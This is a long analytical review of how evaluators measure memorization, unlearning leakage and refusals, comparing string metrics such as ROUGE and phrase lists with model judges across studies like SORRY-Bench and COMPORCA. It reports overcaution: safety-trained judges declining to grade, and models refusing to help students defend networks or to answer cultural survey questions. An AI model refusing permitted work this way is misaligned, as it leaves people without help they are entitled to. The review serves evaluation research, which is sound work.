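Two of Chen and colleagues' examples, both from Llama 2 70B, show that ROUGE-L and the longest common substring can rank outputs in opposite orders. In a scene from *Harry Potter*, the model reproduced 25 consecutive words of the book and then invented the rest. The ROUGE-L score was 0.61, below the 0.8 threshold, so the passage did not count as a copy. In a speech about a stain remover, the model followed the original almost to the end with small changes and scored 0.83, although the longest exact run is only 17 words, counting hyphenated words as one. A rule requiring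 a run of 25 matching tokens would flag the *Harry Potter* passage, which the ROUGE-L threshold does not. Chen and colleagues did not ask people to label literal copying, so there are no human judgments to show which order is right or whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold.

Copyright law covers more than wording. Chen and colleagues quote a 1930 American ruling that, if it didn't, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". They therefore also gave models an opening that matched an event in one of 118 novels, asked them to continue it as an original story, and checked the stories for the novel's other events and characters. They used GPT-4 to extract up to twenty events and a list of characters from a study guide's summary of each novel. They then searched the stories for the characters' names with a string rule, and used Flan-T5-XL, a language model that was already small and old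 in 2024, to decide whether each event occurred.

Human annotators then marked which of the listed events and characters appeared in 82 of the stories.

| Task and grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character names, string rule | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Plot events, Flan-T5-XL | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

(The paper's text gives the F1 score for characters as 0.96, but that is the accuracy. The precision and recall in its table yield 0.94.)

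Base rates explain part of the gap in F1, because F1 tends to fall as the positive class becomes rarer. The scores imply that annotators found about a third of the listed characters in the stories but only about a fifth of the listed events. Balanced accuracy, which does not depend on the base rate, comes to about 0.96 for character names and 0.88 for events.

The rest of the gap is weak evidence about rules and models in general, because the two graders had different tasks. The string rule checked for names, which a string can define, while Flan-T5-XL checked for events, which a writer can describe in many ways. No one tried the string rule on events or Flan-T5-XL on names, and a current model would probably do better on events than Flan-T5-XL did.

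Even names are an imperfect guide to copied characters. The list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes Tom, Jack and Bob, so a story about three unrelated men with those names would match three characters. A story that copied everything about the lawyer Atticus Finch except his name would not match him.

The narrowness of string measures matters most when someone uses them to test a remedy. MemFree decoding prevents a model from writing any word sequence of a set length that also occurs in a protected text. This blocks what a string measure counts, so a low score on that measure is almost guaranteed. MemFree cut Llama 3 70B's literal copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, but barely changed the share of its stories with many copied events (6.9% to 7.2%) or many copied characters (15.6% to 15.5%).

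### Near copies that edit distance missed

Barbero and colleagues looked for a different kind of memorized text, the examples that developers use to teach a model skills such as mathematics or following instructions. These examples are often a trade secret, but the study used OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published its training data. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. They then searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match to each of 100,000 outputs.

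An output counted as memorized if its edit similarity to the closest example was above 0.9, a threshold Google had used for its Gemini 2.5 models. By that standard, the model had memorized almost nothing with either Levenshtein or Indel similarity.

Yet some outputs that fell short were obvious copies. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with a Levenshtein similarity of 0.70. The question, the correct answer and most of the working matched a training example, but the wrong options had different numbers and the layout had changed slightly. Barbero and colleagues also found that longer outputs consistently received lower scores.

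Barbero and colleagues proposed comparing embeddings (numerical representations of the texts) instead of using approximate string matching. The arithmetic problem's embedding had a similarity of 0.99 to the training example's. With a threshold of 0.95, they found far more memorization using embeddings, and they conservatively estimate that approximate string matching would have undercounted it by a factor of ten.

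Part of that factor comes from defining a copy differently. Barbero and colleagues accept that close matching is appropriate for a credit card number or a paragraph from a copyrighted book. But they wanted to know whether a competitor could obtain useful training examples, and a multiple-choice problem with different wrong options is about as useful as the original. A lawyer and a competitor could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same output counts as a copy.

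The factor also depends on the two thresholds, which are on different scales. Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 after reading samples, and they based their view that any reasonable person would recognize these copies on the same reading. An embedding threshold can count texts that aren't copies, because texts with the same template and subject may score highly. BERTScore, which also uses embeddings, gave a similarly high score to the system prompt with its meaning reversed.

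A string measure based on the longest common substring might also have done better. It could have caught the arithmetic problem, whose question matches the training example's word for word. Edit distance missed the problem because it averages the match over the whole text.

The study is good evidence that whole-text edit distance misses copies, but it is not evidence for model judges, because an embedding model only measures similarity and gives no verdict. Using a judge for the whole search would be impractical because comparing every output with every training example would take about 94 billion verdicts. A judge could check only the closest matches found by a measure that needs less compute.

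### Testing whether a model has forgotten a fact

The clearest evidence against ROUGE comes from unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information. Many benchmarks ask the altered model about the facts it should have lost, compute ROUGE between its answer and a reference answer, and treat a low score as successful forgetting. But the evaluator wants to know whether the model still gives the fact in any wording, so string overlap no longer defines what is being measured and is only a proxy for it.

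*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three answers to a question whose reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The paper's scoring appears to treat capital letters and the comma as part of the words, so the last column shows recall recalculated ignoring both.

| Answer | Correct | Published ROUGE-L recall | Ignoring capitals and punctuation |
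|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | Yes | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Cleaning up the text makes the scores less erratic, but the wrong answer still ranks first, so no threshold can accept both correct answers and reject the wrong one.

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which marks a model's answer correct or incorrect given the question and a reference answer. They compared both graders with human verdicts on 360 answers about lesser-known historical events, such as the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. ROUGE-L separated correct from incorrect answers poorly, while the judge matched the human verdicts almost perfectly.

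The test favoured the judge, however. The six human evaluators saw the judge's verdict and had to say whether it was right. People tend to accept a verdict they are shown, which would raise the judge's measured agreement with the evaluators. This tendency could also help explain why all six gave the same verdict on 96.7% of the answers. The effect was probably modest, and unlikely to explain the whole gap between the judge and ROUGE-L, because most reference answers were a single date, name or place that was easy to check.

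ROUGE-L was also a weak representative of lexical metrics. For reference answers this short, the more obvious rule is contains match, which checks whether the response contains the reference answer, but the comparison with human verdicts covered only ROUGE-L. Contains match would also have made mistakes. One reference answer is "73s", so it would have marked "73 seconds" wrong.

Unlike a fixed rule, the judge sometimes failed to produce a usable verdict. On RWKU, an unlearning benchmark about famous people, this happened for about 1% of answers, either because the judge replied with something other than yes or no or because the request failed. Singh and colleagues removed those items from the evaluation.

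On the same benchmark, Singh and colleagues compared how six unlearning methods ranked under ROUGE and under their own procedure. The scores changed much more than the ranking. On the direct questions, only the top two methods swapped places. GradDiff scored 1.6 out of 100 by ROUGE and JensUn, which Singh and colleagues had developed, scored 1.8, with lower scores indicating more forgetting. Under the new procedure, GradDiff still revealed 22.1% of the facts and JensUn 6.1%. But besides changing the grader, the new procedure asks each question in many wordings and counts a fact as remembered if any of the answers is right. Some of the increase, perhaps most of it, comes from these extra questions and not from the new grader.

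Skow and colleagues test a judge more strictly. They built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script to measure whether a fact unlearned in one language remains available in others. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, splits each reference answer into separate facts and labels each one as fully, partly or not disclosed by the model being tested. A person who had not seen the judge's labels graded 192 facts on the same scale.

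| Verdict | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Judge's rate minus human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, partial or no disclosure | 81.8% | 0.64 | – |
| Full disclosure or not | 94.7% | 0.86 | −4.1 points |
| Any disclosure or not | 88.6% | 0.77 | −11.4 points |

The judge recognized complete disclosures well but often missed partial ones that the person identified. An evaluator who relied on it would understate how often a supposedly forgotten fact still leaked in some form. The 95% interval for that shortfall is about 6 to 18 points.

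The judge would probably do better on typical answers than these figures suggest. Skow and colleagues drew half of the sampled answers from cases where Qwen3.5-27B and a second judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed, though such cases seem to make up only about 9% of the full set. Unless the published figures already correct for this, agreement on a random sample would be higher. Only one person rated the answers, so the study can't show how often two people would disagree about what counts as partial disclosure.

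Skow and colleagues did not check extraction strength against the human rater, but they reported it next to the judge's results. Both measures improved with their method, which chooses the languages to use for unlearning. For all three models tested, extraction strength and the rate of full disclosure were lower than with other choices of languages. For Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, extraction strength fell from 0.257 to 0.232 and full disclosure from 29.4% to 25.6%.

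The measures disagreed about which model had forgotten most. With the comparison sets of languages, Llama had the lowest extraction strength, while Qwen had the lowest rate of full disclosure. Neither measure is necessarily at fault, because extraction strength depends on reproducing the exact ending of the reference answer, while the judge accepts the fact in any wording.

### A judge and a string measure on the same runs

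Memorization can also distort tests of what AI agents can do. Muthupandiyan and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, asked coding agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology from scratch. The agents had no internet access and received either the full paper or only its abstract. An agent might succeed by recalling the original code from its training data, so the researchers checked for this in two ways.

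In the first check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each attempt and looked for details of the original tool that the supplied material did not contain. It labelled the evidence of recall as clear, suggestive or absent. The second check measured the share of tokens in the agent's code that were part of a run of at least 25 tokens exactly matching the original.

Both checks pointed to the same tool. ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, dates from 2022, and many programmers have reimplemented it. The judge found clear or suggestive evidence in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with 4 of 24 for RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool released in 2025. Average overlap with the original code reached 6.3% for one group of ProteinMPNN attempts but never exceeded 0.3% for RFdiffusion3. (The third tool's code is private, so only the judge could assess it.)

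The results for ProteinMPNN also mostly agree about which agents recalled the code. Each row covers three attempts.

| Agent | Material supplied | Clear evidence | Suggestive evidence | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 2 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paper | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paper | 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
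| Kimi K3 | Paper | 3 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 0 | 2 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Paper | 0 | 3 | 0.2% |

The judge reported clear evidence of recall in seven attempts, six of them in the three rows with the highest overlap. Its "suggestive" label agrees much less with the string measure. The judge gave that label to five of the six Qwen attempts, where overlap was 0.2% or less. Overlap this low may mean nothing, since the RFdiffusion3 attempts had similar figures even for agents in which the judge found no sign of recall.

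Qwen may have remembered how ProteinMPNN works and written its own code, which a 25-token match would miss. Or the judge may have been too quick to suspect Qwen, whose attempts also received all seven of the judge's flags on the other two tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues warn that the judge, Sonnet 4.6, is weaker than the agents it graded and that its labels may contain errors in both directions. To tell which explanation is right, a person would have to read the Qwen records and check the details that the judge thought Qwen had recalled.

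## Refusals: phrase lists and judges against human labels

Researchers have tested refusal detectors against far more human labels than they have leak or copying detectors, and lexical metrics do worse on refusals. Phrase lists have matched human labels better than some weak judges and some models that used a different definition of refusal from the annotators. They did worse than the alternative in every comparison with a strong judge or a well-matched trained classifier.

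A phrase list can miss a refusal that uses none of its phrases ("Let's talk about something else") or flag a helpful answer that contains one. Adding phrases catches more refusals but also flags more helpful answers.

Both errors occurred in the November 2026 bias study by Kashif and colleagues. The pattern missed some refusals because of a curly apostrophe, and a few of its matches were false alarms. In the set of responses that contained the false alarms, all 54 matches at the very start of a response were refusals. Of the 13 later matches, four were false alarms inside substantive answers of roughly 500 to 1,350 characters. Counting only opening phrases would have removed all four false alarms but missed the other nine matches, which were refusals.

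Kashif and colleagues also searched the unmatched responses for other refusal wordings and found no more refusals. That is reassuring, but because this search also relied on wording, it could have missed a response that changed the subject without declining.

### The 2024 comparison on SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared a phrase list with more than thirty other graders in a much larger test. The test used 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, with 16 responses to each from various models. Half of the responses answered the original request, and half answered an altered version, such as one in another language, in Morse code or with a persuasive argument attached. Six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 responses. On 100 responses that all six labelled, the average pairwise kappa was about 0.90.

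The annotators labelled a response a fulfilment if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the unsafe request, even after an apology or a warning. They labelled everything else a refusal, including nonsense and responses that only repeated the request. By this definition, about 70% of the responses were refusals.

Xie and colleagues set aside 2,640 labels for training and tested the graders on the other 4,400. Their phrase list came from a 2023 paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The list marks a response as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal". The table gives kappa for some of the graders, multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

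| Grader | Kappa × 100 | Refusals recognized | Fulfilments recognized | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the labels | 83.8 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 0.88 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the labels | 74.6 | 89.6% | 87.8% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.5 | 95.8% | 71.9% | 0.84 |
| WildGuard | 60.6 | 73.8% | 97.7% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 39.6 | 94.0% | 40.3% | 0.67 |
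| **Phrase list** | 37.3 | 74.5% | 65.9% | 0.70 |
| MD-Judge | 36.0 | 82.0% | 55.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B, reasoning step by step | 32.1 | 87.3% | 42.3% | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, with labelled examples | 13.6 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning step by step | −50.8 | 16.2% | 15.4% | 0.16 |

(WildGuard and MD-Judge are trained classifiers that other groups built for safety grading in general.)

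The phrase list agreed with people on roughly 72% of the responses, hardly more than the 70% for a grader that calls everything a refusal. It missed a quarter of the refusals and mistook a third of the fulfilments for refusals. Both errors fit the definition of a refusal, which includes nonsense and repeated requests even though they contain no apology, and excludes help with an unsafe request even though the model often adds that the activity is illegal.

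The list's lead over MD-Judge is too small to matter. A second table in the paper, with slightly different figures, puts the two at 37.4 and 37.2. The list beats some model judges by much more. Of the 22 combinations of model and prompt that involved no training, six scored below the phrase list, and all six used prompts that either asked the model to reason first or showed it labelled examples.

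Llama-3-70B had the most surprising result of the six. It scored 71.5 when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 32.1 when the prompt asked for reasoning first. The model could clearly do the task, so the prompt must have caused the drop, but Xie and colleagues don't explain how. The same change lowered GPT-4o's score only from 78.9 to 74.9.

When a model judge performs about as well as the phrase list, which one scores higher depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning scores higher than the list on kappa but lower on balanced accuracy, because it identified only 40% of the fulfilments. An evaluator measuring how often a model helps with unsafe requests would have been better off with the phrase list.

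The scores above 80 all belong to models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on their own labels. The training data included six labelled responses to each of the 440 test requests, so these models had already seen what fulfilling each request looks like. They would probably score lower on new requests. But GPT-4o, which had no such training, still scored more than twice as high as the phrase list.

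Speed is a weak reason to prefer the phrase list. The list took almost no time to grade one model's responses to all 440 requests, but BERT, a very small language model by current standards, took only about four seconds. GPT-4o took about 260 seconds.

### Judges that decline to grade

Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning scored −50.8 and Gemma-7B with labelled examples scored −54.5, while random guessing would score about 0. Both judges often gave no verdict because they had gone through safety training and responded to the unsafe request in the grading instructions by declining to continue. Their negative scores therefore don't necessarily mean that they systematically confused refusals with fulfilments.

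Xie and colleagues counted each missing verdict as a disagreement with the human label, so a judge that never gave a verdict would have a raw agreement of 0. If humans labeled 70% of the responses as refusals, this judge would appear to label the other 30% as refusals. The agreement expected by chance would then be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and kappa would be −0.42 / 0.58, or −0.72. A score near −0.5 therefore mostly reflects missing verdicts and doesn't measure how accurate the judge was when it did answer.

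Results from the versions of these models without safety training support this explanation. Given labelled examples and a slightly adapted prompt, the untuned Gemma-7B scored 63.9 and the untuned Mistral-7B 71.4, compared with −54.5 and 13.6 for the safety-trained versions. The untuned Llama-3-8B scored only 22.1, so declining was not Llama's only problem. Fine-tuning on the human labels brought all three safety-trained models above 80.

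How an evaluator handles missing verdicts can change the result considerably. Xie and colleagues counted them as errors, which is fair to anyone choosing a grader, because a judge that returns no verdict is no use to them. Leaving them out would overstate the judge's performance if it tends to decline on the most harmful material. A phrase list always returns a verdict, which is an advantage over small safety-trained judges, though not over GPT-4o in this test.

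### Smaller checks in 2026

More recent studies have mostly checked a single detector on a few hundred responses before using it for something else. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase list and WildGuard on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used regular expressions, search patterns that can each match several wordings, to measure how often models refused to help students defend computer networks in a competition.

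The other two studies used model judges. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort responses to harmful requests by how much of the requested content they contained. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) asked models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used the small model Gemma-3-4B to detect refusals.

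| Study | Grader | Responses checked | What the labels distinguish | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Phrase list | 401 from XSTest | Refusal or not | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuard | The same 401 | Refusal or not | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| Campbell and colleagues | Regular expressions | 200 on cyber defence | Refusal or not, with deflection and vague help counted as refusal | 80.0% | 0.60 |
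| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 100 to harmful requests | Full, partial or no delivery | 95.0% | 0.857 |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 500 that the judge had called refusals | Substantive answer or not | 72.8% | – |

Only the two XSTest rows compare graders on the same responses. On those responses, WildGuard made 15 errors and the phrase list made about 40. But Joad and colleagues had left out the 49 of their 450 responses on which their three annotators disagreed, which made the task easier for both graders. On all 450, WildGuard agreed with an individual annotator 91% of the time on average, and the phrase list did so 86% of the time. With one annotator, the agreement rates were nearly equal, at 88.0% for WildGuard and 87.6% for the phrase list.

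Many of the contested responses were partly helpful. One reply to a user asking where to take a friend for dinner was a question about what food the friend liked. Another was a disclaimer that, as an AI, the model couldn't give specific advice on pests, followed by some general information. WildGuard classified both as refusals, while the annotators were divided.

A phrase list may therefore be good enough on XSTest for detecting large differences. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used one to count how many of the benchmark's 250 harmless requests a model refused. By that count, Qwen3-8B refused 62.4% after one kind of training and 24.0% after another. Errors as large as those Joad and colleagues found are unlikely to create a gap that wide, although they could easily create one of a few percentage points.

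The cyber-defence check shows that a phrase list can be a poor fit for its subject. Campbell and colleagues' patterns flagged 100 of the 200 responses as refusals, while people labelled 70 as refusals. The 40 disagreements were 35 false alarms and five missed refusals, so recall was 0.93 but precision was only 0.65. Besides "I can't help", the patterns included "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which are quite likely to appear in an answer that explains how a piece of malware works.

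These false alarms may have inflated the study's main finding. The patterns flagged 30.5% of responses to requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of responses to other requests. But a helpful answer about an exploit is more likely to mention that something is potentially malicious, so some of the difference could come from the detector rather than the models.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their overall refusal rate of 12.2% is an upper bound, because the patterns flagged more of the sample than people did. That doesn't necessarily follow. They describe the 200 responses as a random sample, yet the patterns flagged 50% of them, four times the overall rate. The sample probably contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. If so, 65% of the flagged responses and 5% of the unflagged ones were refusals, and the true overall rate is about

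0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 = 0.123.

The false alarms and the missed refusals would then cancel almost exactly. This estimate is rough, since it depends on only five missed refusals.

GPT-5.5 had much better conditions in the study by Li and colleagues. Its prompt came from the human annotators' own codebook and included 25 worked examples. The two annotators agreed with each other on every one of the 100 responses, so there was little ambiguity for the judge to resolve. Refusal is also one of the easier properties of a response to judge. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of psychologically informed refusals, the kappa between two annotators was 0.85 on whether a response refused, but only 0.20 on its psychological grounding.

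In the study of cultural questions, the lexical rule corrected errors by the judge, Gemma-3-4B. Three annotators read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 136 of them (27.2%). These responses typically included a disclaimer about having no survey data or being unable to offer personal opinions, then gave a number on the survey's scale. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.98).

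Before the annotation, Zahraei and colleagues ran a rule-based check on the same 500 responses. Annotators confirmed 123 of the 138 responses it marked as probable answers and disputed none of the 345 it marked as clear refusals. The rule probably did so well because the survey required a number, which is easy to find in a text. The test covered only responses that the judge had labeled as refusals, so it can't show how many refusals the judge missed.

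The judge's mistakes affected some models much more than others. FANAR-1.9B is a small Arabic model that tends to write long, hedged replies. It appeared to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but the gap shrank to 1.9 points after Zahraei and colleagues used the rule to correct the labels.

### Noncompliance in four million training examples

Phrase lists score lowest on a dataset in which few of the positive cases look like safety refusals. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4,233,923 examples in OpenOrca, a collection of requests and responses, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for teaching models to follow instructions. Researchers who study how training data affects refusals need to know which examples contain them, and there are too many to read by hand.

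Glass and Miron labelled all noncompliance, not only refusals. Many of the noncompliant responses are answers to reading questions, such as "The context does not provide an answer to the question." Such an answer counts as noncompliant even if it is correct. If the request had listed "not enough information" as an option, choosing it would have counted as compliance.

They ran LongCat-2.0, a very large open-weight model, as the judge over the whole corpus five times. It labelled 94.75% of the rows compliant every time and 1.28% noncompliant every time, while its labels for the remaining 3.97% varied. One person then labelled 450 rows, 150 from each of these three groups, without seeing the judge's labels. A second annotator labelled 150 of the same rows and agreed with the first on 96.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.93.

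A researcher who ran the judge twice to collect noncompliant rows would get two noticeably different sets. Each pass flagged only about 3% of the corpus, and between 52% and 60% of the rows it flagged were not flagged in all five passes. Any two passes still agreed on about 98% of the rows, mostly because neither flagged them.

A majority vote over the five passes agreed with the human labels on 82.4% of the 450 rows, slightly less than the 83.3% for the single pass without random sampling. When only one or two passes flagged a row, the majority was wrong more often than right, because people usually labeled these rows noncompliant. Keeping only the unanimous rows raised agreement to 92.0%, but Glass and Miron point out that this leaves out the difficult rows without improving their labels.

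They then tested published refusal detectors on the same human labels, along with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which received the same prompt as LongCat-2.0.

| Detector | Type | Share of human-labelled noncompliance found | Rows flagged in the corpus | Precision against the corpus labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List from the 2023 jailbreak paper | Phrase list | 4.1% | 29,163 | 12.6% |
| XSTest list | Phrase list | 5.4% | 146,450 | 7.1% |
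| Do-Not-Answer Longformer | Trained classifier | 0.4% | 3,918 | 26.0% |
| DistilRoBERTa-rejection | Trained classifier | 1.7% | 15,640 | 14.8% |
| Minos-v1 | Trained classifier | 17.0% | 60,495 | 21.5% |
| WildGuard | Trained classifier | 94.1% | 378,318 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Model judge | 8.7% | – | – |

Of the 241 rows that people called noncompliant, the two phrase lists found 10 and 13. They also raised many false alarms, and 81% of the rows flagged by the jailbreak list had been called compliant in all five passes. OpenOrca contains many kinds of ordinary text, and a story or a translation can easily include "I cannot".

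The low recall understates how well the lists find refusals. They match apologies and statements of inability, and a sentence like "There isn't enough information provided" contains neither. Glass and Miron acknowledge that they labelled a broader class than the lists target. The lists would do much better on explicit refusals.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 8.7% probably has the same cause. It found only 21 of the 241 noncompliant rows, but its overall agreement of 50.7% implies that it classified about 207 of the 209 compliant rows correctly, which would be unlikely if it couldn't follow the task. When it disagreed with LongCat-2.0 on clearly noncompliant rows, most of the responses stated that the text didn't contain the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually labeled such responses compliant.

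The prompt's wording allowed that reading. Its question was whether the assistant "declines to fulfill the request", its positive class was named "REFUSAL", and it did not mention unanswerable questions, which the human annotators' codebook classified as noncompliance. LongCat-2.0's interpretation of the prompt happened to be closer to the codebook. Adding a sentence about unanswerable questions to the prompt might have raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score considerably, but Glass and Miron did not test this.

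Different definitions of refusal may also help explain WildGuard's uneven results. It found 94.1% of the noncompliance here, but only 73.8% of the refusals in SORRY-Bench. Glass and Miron count a failed or off-target attempt as compliance, while Xie and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it offers no real help, even if the model attempted the task. A classifier that looks for attempts will fit Glass and Miron's definition better.

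### Why WildGuard's precision is so low

WildGuard found 96.8% of the noncompliant rows, but its precision against the corpus labels was only 19.5%, mostly because noncompliant rows are rare. Among rows with a unanimous label, there are about 74 compliant rows for every noncompliant one. WildGuard's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the compliant rows, which is 4.0 false alarms for each noncompliant row. Its precision was therefore 0.968 / (0.968 + 4.0), or 0.195. On the 450 human-labelled rows, where more than half are noncompliant, WildGuard's published scores imply a precision of about 0.85.

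The 19.5% may be too low because it measures agreement with LongCat-2.0, not with people. People found noncompliance in 4 of the 150 sampled rows that the judge had labeled compliant in all five passes. Four rows are too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate the whole compliant group would contain about 107,000 noncompliant rows, twice as many as the judge flagged in all five passes. WildGuard's true precision would then be nearly 60% if it caught all of these rows and slightly below 20% if it caught none.

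Even at the lower figure, WildGuard could serve as a first filter, because it removes more than 90% of the corpus and keeps most of the noncompliance that people recognized in the labelled sample. Neither phrase list could do this. The lists found more noncompliance than two of the trained classifiers, Do-Not-Answer Longformer and DistilRoBERTa-rejection, but developers had built those models to recognize refusals in a narrower sense. As on SORRY-Bench, the lists outperformed only models that were weak or poorly matched to the annotators' definition.

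## Controlled tests of what makes judges err

Comparisons on natural outputs show how often a judge disagrees with people but seldom why, because a response that a judge gets wrong may be long, apologetic and vague at once. A controlled test changes one thing, such as the wording of the answer or the material the judge is given, and keeps the rest the same. Many of these tests use trivia questions or news summaries, so the kinds of error they reveal carry over to safety work better than their exact numbers do.

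### Answers with an obvious verdict

Thakur and colleagues chose trivia because people hardly ever disagree about it. Nine models answered the same 400 questions. Each judge saw the question, a list of accepted answers and the model's response, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Of the 13 judges, 11 were language models, and the other two were exact match and contains match. Three people graded 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with their majority vote at a Scott's pi of 0.96. (This is slightly flattering, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority.)

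The three best judges, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, reached a pi of 0.87 or 0.88. Contains match reached 0.64, ahead of Llama 3 8B (0.60), Llama 2 7B (0.47) and Gemma 2B (0.26).

Thakur and colleagues then replaced the models' answers with artificial ones. One set contained only correct answers, copied word for word from the accepted ones. The other sets contained only wrong answers, with one set using "Yes" every time, another using "Sure", and another repeating the question. Many judges sometimes rejected the copied answers. Most handled the repeated questions well, but some accepted "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B misjudged a significant number of the artificial answers, despite a pi of 0.69 on real ones.

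The researchers suspect that when a response is irrelevant, a judge may instead grade one of the accepted answers listed in its prompt. Smaller judges were also more likely to accept a response if the matching answer came early in that list, and Llama 2 7B changed its verdict on "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen, when the researchers reshuffled the list.

Exact match can't make these mistakes. It accepts a copied answer wherever that answer appears in the list of accepted answers, and it rejects "Yes" unless "Yes" is on the list. Contains match is nearly as safe, but it can mark a response correct for repeating a question that contains its own answer, such as "Is the Dead Sea above or below sea level?"

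On real answers, even the best judges often accepted ones that were too vague, such as "Edward" where the accepted answer was "Edward VI". GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of these, compared with 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 23% and 97%. The human annotators were told to reject vague answers, but the judges' main prompt did not mention them, so part of this failure is another mismatch of definitions. Contains match rejects "Edward" unless the list of accepted answers includes it, but it also rejects many answers that people accept. On average, it marked 55% of all answers correct, while people marked 70% correct.

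Spelling out the rules in the prompt helped only the strongest judges. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts of roughly 45 to 300 tokens. With the longer prompts, agreement rose slightly for the three best judges and fell for the others.

The judges also tended to be lenient. Thakur and colleagues model a judge as grading properly with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise tossing a coin that lands on "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>. Their formulas simplify to:

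- P<sub>c</sub> = recall + specificity − 1
- P<sub>+</sub> = share of wrong answers accepted / (share of wrong answers accepted + share of right answers rejected)

A P<sub>+</sub> above 0.5 therefore means that the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Llama 2 70B had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.66 and a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.99, so it accepted about 34% of wrong answers and rejected almost no right ones. GPT-4 Turbo had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.87 and a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.69, so it accepted about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones. Only JudgeLM 7B has a published P<sub>+</sub> below 0.5, at 0.19. That figure may be a mistake, because JudgeLM gave higher marks than people did on average, which fits a value of 0.81 much better.

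All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. In Singh and colleagues' unlearning study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded short factual answers almost perfectly, which suggests that current models rarely reject a copied answer. They may still misjudge vague answers, since Qwen3.5-27B often missed partial disclosures in Skow and colleagues' study.

### Apologies, length and order

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran similar tests on safety verdicts. They showed 11 judges 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and asked which response was safer or whether the two were equally safe. The judges matched the majority of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. On self-harm, every judge scored below 60%. The annotators worked from a detailed rubric that the judges did not see.

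The researchers then added features that should not affect safety: an opening apology, an invented source, a closing offer of further help, or longer wording with the same meaning. They also swapped the order of the two responses. In one test, the judge compared a response with its own altered copy, so the right verdict was always a tie. In a more realistic test, they altered every response from one of two competing models and measured the change in that model's win rate. Positive numbers in the table mean that a judge favoured the added feature, or the response shown first.

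| Feature | Net preference between near-identical copies, range over judges | Change in a model's win rate, range over judges | Median size of that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 points | −8 to +15 points | 8 |
| Order | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 | 13 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 | 5 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 | 1 |
| Offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 | 0 |

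GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer, although both copies contained the same harmful material. The effect was much smaller when the responses differed in more than the apology, but a shift of 15 points could still easily reverse a comparison between two models of similar safety. Command R preferred the copy without the apology, so no single correction would work for every judge.

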